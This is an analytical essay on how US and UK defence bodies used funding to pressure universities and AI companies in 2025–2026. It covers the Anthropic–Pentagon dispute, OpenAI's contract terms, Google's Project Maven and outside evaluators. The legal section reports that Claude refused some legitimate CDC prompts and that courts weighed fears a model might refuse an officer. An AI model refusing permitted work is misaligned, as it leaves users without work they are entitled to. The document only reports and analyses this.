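Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 2026 decisions about Harvard and Brown mostly concerned military education. In February the DoD said it would end graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programmes for serving personnel at Harvard from the 2026–27 academic year, although current students could finish. Hegseth called the university "woke" in a social media post, and he and the department also cited alleged antisemitism and research ties to China.

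Neither Hegseth nor the department specifically mentioned Harvard's research money. Higher Ed Dive reported that the university had received about $300 million from the DoD between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and that a spokesperson would not say whether that money was at risk. The DoD can therefore withdraw officers from Harvard courses without ending its grants to Harvard computer scientists.

In April 2025 the US government froze $2.2 billion in research funding to Harvard after the university rejected demands over allegations that it had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. A federal judge struck down the freeze that September. A university can therefore get an independent decision on whether a withdrawal was lawful, but Harvard waited about five months for one, and the judge does not decide whether the research should continue.

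Later in February 2026 Hegseth extended the ban on service members to many more universities, including Brown, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon to cut ties with top universities and think tanks*. He accused them of indoctrinating service members. Some of the universities had already accepted demands from the administration, so settling with one part of the government did not necessarily protect a university from another. Barring officers from courses at MIT and Carnegie Mellon does not in itself end the research either does for the DoD.

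Since 2014, Brown had worked with the Naval War College, which educates military officers, on national security research, teaching and fellowships. The DoD ended the partnership in October 2026. Blake (2026) reported in *DOD Ends Partnership Between Brown, Naval War College* that Hegseth explained the decision in a speech the following month. He said that such partnerships had made military colleges "dangerously civilianized", and that Brown was more ideologically biased than Harvard or Columbia.

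The effect on research at Brown is hard to judge. The university said it hoped to preserve its collaborations with the college, but that it was unclear how far they could continue. A DoD spokesman declined to say how much money was involved, according to *Pentagon Ends Brown University Partnership Over DEI Concerns*, a version of the story on the news aggregator Head Topics. Hegseth objected to the influence of civilian academics on officers. A university committee worried about military influence on academics might also want the two institutions to work together less, but for nearly the opposite reason.

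### Thirty universities and their foreign partners

In August 2026 the DoD used the threat of withdrawal to change whom universities work with. It ordered 30 American universities to audit their links with foreign institutions on its Section 1286 list, named after a section of a 2018 defence law. The list covers 130 institutions, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. The universities also had to examine links with organisations associated with the successors to Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres backed by the Chinese government.

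The Department of War (2026) said the notices were meant to protect taxpayer-funded research from theft and foreign exploitation. Each university had to examine its collaborations, assess whether sensitive research was exposed, and adopt plans to reduce the risks, including by ending problematic partnerships. The department sent the notices on 17 August and wanted reports by 31 August. A university that failed to comply could lose eligibility for future federal research funding.

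Part of this policy is based on legislation. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) describes how Congress barred the DoD from funding fundamental research in collaboration with listed institutions or anyone they employ. A senior DoD official can waive the ban in individual cases if doing so serves national security. Without a waiver, for example, an American professor could not use a new DoD grant to study the robustness of vision systems with an employee of the University of Science and Technology of China, which is on the list, even if they planned to publish everything.

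The DoD did not publish the notices, and its announcement did not describe any way to appeal. A US official gave reporters the universities' names, but neither the official nor the announcement explained why the DoD had chosen them, according to DefenseScoop. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college and university presidents, said the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She also worried that the DoD would blame universities for partnerships that predated the list. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), her organisation had helped to develop the list's first version, and she said most of its members had since moved away from such partnerships.

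On 19 October the DoD announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it was concerned about. They had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). Some of these were precautionary and involved organisations that were not on the list. The DoD praised seven universities for doing more than the minimum. It did not indicate that any of the 30 would lose its funding, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026), which relayed DefenseScoop's account.

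The total overstates the change if other cases resemble Virginia Tech's, which The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026) describes. The university had already decided in 2025 to close its joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University in China and had stopped admitting students, but it had planned to let enrolled students continue until 2029. After the order, it decided to close the programme at the end of the current academic year. What will happen to the remaining students is unclear. A relationship with Shandong University also came up in the audit. It had involved no active collaboration since 2019, although joint papers from the earlier work had appeared more recently.

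Even so, the order achieved a lot without requiring the DoD to cancel a single grant. A university usually has much more to lose from exclusion from federal research funding than from ending one foreign partnership. A foundation with a $2 million grant is in the opposite position. This difference in stakes also explains the precautionary terminations. A university that keeps a permitted partnership gains one collaboration, but may have to explain itself if the DoD later adds the partner to its list.

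Of the DoD's decisions described here, this one comes closest to judging the military consequences of research, since the DoD asked who might exploit the results. An American academic who did not want to help develop Chinese weapons might welcome the audits for that reason. But the DoD considered only the danger from foreign governments. An ethics committee would also have to ask what the American armed forces might do with the research. The audits could not address that question because the DoD was protecting research it had paid for and wanted to use.

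### Pressure on the Alan Turing Institute

In Britain, a civilian ministry used its funding to push researchers towards defence. In 2024 the government agreed to give £100 million over five years to the Alan Turing Institute, a charity that is the country's national institute for data science and AI. The institute already did some defence and security research, alongside work on subjects such as health and the environment.

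In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr. He wanted defence and national security at the core of its work, and suggested that it might need leaders with a more relevant background. He also said that the government could review its longer-term funding the following year. He cited national security and Britain's ability to develop important AI for itself. He did not accuse the institute of unethical research or propose to end its funding immediately.

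The institute had little room to refuse. Without its core grant, it would have had to raise some £20 million a year from companies, charities and competitive research grants, and most of those funders would have wanted to pay for particular projects rather than basic costs. Gurr replied that the institute would do more on defence and national security. In August some staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, that the threat to its funding put the institute at risk of collapse. They also criticised the institute's leadership and internal culture. The commission can investigate whether trustees are managing a charity properly, but it cannot order a minister to keep funding one.

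The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down. In October Gurr set out a new programme to protect the country from hostile threats, and Blythe Crawford, a former commander of the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, was to advise on how the institute could best support defence. Before Kyle sent his letter, the institute had been cutting jobs and closing projects, and many staff had lost confidence in its leaders, so the letter does not explain every change.

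The change of direction is easier to attribute to the minister. His threat was effective because the government provided a large share of the institute's money and nobody else was likely to replace it. A foundation's threat might fail for the same reasons. The change could lead to useful safety research, for instance on whether military AI systems are reliable enough to use. But the minister, not the institute's scientists, chose defence as a priority for the whole institute. He did so before anyone had proposed individual projects whose likely benefits and harms the scientists could weigh or an ethics committee could review.

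## Do these checks reach defence contracts held by AI companies?

The minister who pushed the Alan Turing Institute towards defence controlled a large part of its income. The DoD has much less financial hold over the biggest AI companies. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, about 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that the company claimed, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. Such a company can refuse a defence contract, or insist on conditions, more easily than a university whose laboratories depend on federal money. But it lacks most of the checks that a university applies, and its managers can usually drop a condition as easily as they adopted it.

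### The 2025 prototype agreements

OpenAI's agreement was the first of the four, and Anthropic, Google and xAI had theirs by July 2025. The DoD may spend up to $200 million on each, and it committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start. A DoD official said the work would include "agentic workflows", in which AI agents complete routine tasks that people used to do.

The agreements also cover some safety work, including the companies' risk forecasts. The disputed "minimal refusal rates" document is about OpenAI's testing task, which is meant for "national security problem sets". The Intercept found nothing in the released pages to explain what these were, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is checking that a model recognises civilians or that it does what an officer asks.

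More is known about how the DoD tests Anthropic's model, Claude, because Anthropic sued the department in 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the process. Before a new version goes into use, the DoD and the companies that run its cloud computing give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and it can't see the prompts that the DoD later gives the model.

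The DoD sets the tests for the products it buys, judges the results and decides who may see them. This makes sense for finding out whether a product works, since the DoD knows its own tasks best, but it is a weak check on what the product is for.

### What a company has instead

| In a university | In an AI company | Who can set the company's version aside |
|---|---|---|
| An IRB reviews research on people | The same rules apply if the DoD pays for the research | Not the company |
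| A contracts office protects the freedom to publish | Lawyers negotiate the terms, and may accept secrecy | Management |
| A panel like Stanford's considers harm to society | A usage policy forbids some uses, and safety staff test the models | Management |
| A professor can usually decline a grant and keep her job | An employee can object, ask to move or resign | Management, by ignoring the objection |
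| Other scientists check published results | Outside evaluators examine models by invitation | The company, or the DoD on its classified networks |

A usage policy comes closest to an ethics review because it concerns how people use the technology, but it can change quickly. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. The contract terms OpenAI published eight months later contain no such general ban.

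Someone also has to notice when a customer breaks the policy. Anthropic could not do this for Claude Gov, the DoD's version of Claude. The software gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring system could not block anything. Anthropic's limits on the DoD were purely contractual, so it had to trust the department to keep to them.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the DoD was looser than its public one and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the DoD gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million agreement.

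In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a DoD platform. The DoD told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the DoD's head of research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

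On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the DoD.

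Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the DoD's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the DoD, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael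 emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

The punishment cost far more than the contract was worth. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other DoD-related clients, and its total revenue in 2026 falling by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the risks of association. But refusal also won it some customers. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute. A university that refused a grant would be unlikely to see a similar benefit.

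### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because the DoD had used two different laws against it. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued an injunction suspending the measures before her. She wrote that if the DoD was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called the decision a disgrace. The injunction did not require the DoD to use Anthropic's products or stop it from lawfully changing suppliers (Lin, 2026).

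The DoD's technology chief said at the time that the ban stood regardless, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The injunction did not cover the designation under the second law, and on 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active military conflict.

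Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. She also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on. The government based its whole case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the DoD had deployed it, and the government did not answer that evidence. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

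On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the DoD. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, such as an intention to sabotage, and the appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had none. The majority read the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as requiring no bad motive, though the dissenting judge thought it required one.

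The two courts also gave different weight to similar evidence. In 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and nothing suggested it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The appeals court thought Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency helped make it reasonable for the DoD to fear that the model might also refuse an officer in a battle.

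The fear has some basis, because the DoD can test a model thoroughly and still miss the one situation in which it refuses. But the majority's reasoning applies well beyond Anthropic's contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, and held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Most large AI companies train their models to decline dangerous requests as ordinary safety work. On this reading, the DoD can exclude a supplier because of the results of that work, however good the supplier's intentions.

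Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

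For now, the DoD can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their DoD work, but other agencies can buy it. On 27 October Anthropic announced a discounted agreement covering all three branches of the federal government as well as state and local bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

Anthropic's refusal has kept its own model out of uses it thought unsafe, and the company has lost its DoD business as a result. The refusal has not kept AI out of those uses, since by 1 May 2026 the DoD had agreements with eight other companies for AI on its classified networks.

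### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI, one of the eight, reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI listed three "red lines" for its technology, under which the DoD would not use it to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. Yet the published contract language allows the DoD to use the technology "for all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected.

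The clause on weapons shows how both can be true. It forbids the DoD from letting the AI independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid letting the AI direct it. The main DoD policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an internal rule that the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

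OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment, but gives no date in the sentence about human control. The full contract, which is not public, may settle the point.

OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link, but it would not prevent a model in a data centre from drawing up a list of targets for people to approve in a few seconds each. Rosen notes that armed forces already use AI to generate targets and support decisions, and that neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the danger to civilians.

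The amendment of 2 March clarified the surveillance limit. It forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, and it closes an obvious gap by covering personal data that the government buys from companies. The DoD also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for the DoD to collect information about Americans while watching someone else. Rosen adds that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners.

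OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic had in one respect. OpenAI says that it runs its own safety software on the DoD's deployment, can update it, and can use it to check independently that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic could do none of this with Claude Gov. It is odd that the DoD accepted this control from OpenAI while accusing Anthropic of a power to interfere that it did not have. The DoD may have objected less to technical control than to a supplier that argued with it in public.

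OpenAI says it could end the contract if the DoD broke the terms, but this may be difficult. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that contracts under the ordinary procurement rules require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. Stopping early can also damage the supplier's record when it bids for other government work. Under an other transaction agreement, OpenAI's right to stop would depend on what it negotiated.

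### A safety researcher inside the contract

OpenAI also promised to have safety and alignment researchers with security clearances "in the loop", which could be valuable. If one of them noticed that officers were asking a model to rank people as targets when the DoD had tested it only for summarising reports, she would understand the danger better than a contracting officer. She could also see it months before a journalist obtained the contract.

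OpenAI says these researchers will help improve its systems over time, but not that they can stop a use or that anyone must record their objections. Being in the loop could mean approving each new application or just attending a weekly meeting.

She could ask for other work or resign, but she has no tenure, and a replacement could take over her access. Publishing would be harder still, because her evidence would probably be classified. She would then need the DoD's permission, and OpenAI might also object. A university that follows the rules on fundamental research would have refused such limits on publishing before she started.

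She has more legal protection if she wants to report a concern. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a defence contractor may not punish an employee for reporting lawbreaking, gross mismanagement of a contract or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. She could go to a member of Congress or an inspector general, for example, but could not give classified material to a newspaper. The law refers to contracts and grants, so its protection is less certain under "other transaction" agreements. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of such risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

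That exclusion matters because the dispute with Anthropic was about lawful uses. These laws may not clearly protect a researcher who reports a use she thinks is legal but wrong. Her best remaining option may be to persuade colleagues to object with her.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees successfully opposed the company's defence contract for Project Maven, which involved identifying objects such as cars, buildings and people in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology.

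Google's managers had told staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Staff replied in their letter that once the DoD had the technology, it could easily use it to help with both. A university panel might have raised the same objection before the contract was signed, but Google's staff raised it after the work had begun.

Google refused to cancel the contract, and Trope thinks it probably had no right to cancel it. Google finished the work and did not seek a follow-on contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in many other areas, and within three years it had contracts to detect corrosion on Navy ships from drone images, support aircraft maintenance for the Air Force and supply cloud security to a DoD unit.

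Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, became a leading contractor, and in 2024 the DoD awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software. The DoD also had no trouble finding companies for other AI work. In 2019, the head of its Defense Innovation Unit said that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project.

The change at Google did not last. In February 2025 the company removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and by May 2026 it was supplying AI for the DoD's classified systems. Staff protest had also become riskier. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

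Employees still had some influence in 2026. Protests by OpenAI's staff and customers helped bring about the March amendment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies told the court that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. But these briefs opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic, which is safer for employees than opposing their own employers' contracts, and neither OpenAI nor Google withdrew from its DoD work.

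### Outside evaluators

An evaluator who doesn't work for the company has less to lose by criticising it. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear whether these commitments cover models built for defence. Both companies were responding to the general dangers of increasingly capable AI, and a company could honour its commitment fully for its commercial models while keeping evaluators away from its military ones.

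To see how officers use a model on a classified network, an evaluator would need a security clearance and the DoD's permission as well as the company's consent. Even Anthropic could not see how officers used Claude. Without access, an evaluator could still examine the general model from which the company made the military version. This might reveal whether the general model deceives its users or can help to build a biological weapon. It would reveal much less about a version trained to refuse fewer requests, or about mistakes that appear only with real surveillance footage.

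The DoD could close part of this gap by requiring an independent test before it accepts a model, and by letting cleared evaluators report to Congress as well as to the department. The companies could ask for both in their contracts. But the evaluators would judge how well a model performs a task, and they could find that it identifies targets accurately without settling whether the DoD should use it to choose them.

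### Who should set the limits

Hegseth answered that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". His view has considerable merit, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and companies change their minds for commercial reasons, as Google did about weapons. Academics have no better claim to make these decisions. A professor who would be alarmed if a defence contractor decided which wars are just should hesitate to give an AI company the same power just because she agrees with it.

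The DoD also objected on practical grounds. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders expected the DoD to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for the company to respond. Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

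But a supplier that declines to sell something has no veto if the customer can buy it elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the DoD switch to one. The argument about democracy supports the DoD's right to end the contract, but it is a much weaker justification for forbidding every military contractor to do business with Anthropic. The objection would be stronger if one company had the only usable model, because that company could then decide, through its terms, what the armed forces could do.

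Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who does not defend the DoD's position, also finds it worrying that companies decide what safeguards to put on a state's use of force. She told The Intercept that such decisions are ultimately the state's obligation. Rosen agrees that contracts cannot replace law. She points out that OpenAI's safeguards came from hurried private negotiations that Congress did not oversee, which makes them hard to defend as an act of democratic government.

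Congress is part of the elected government, and "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the laws it has passed. If those laws barely cover AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, the phrase leaves most decisions to the department that wants to use the technology. Congress could, for instance, write the DoD's policy on human control of weapons into statute and restrict what the government does with personal data it buys. Both rules would bind the DoD whichever company supplied the model. The proposals before Congress so far include a Senate bill on incident reporting by the DoD's large AI suppliers, which would help legislators learn about failures after they happen.
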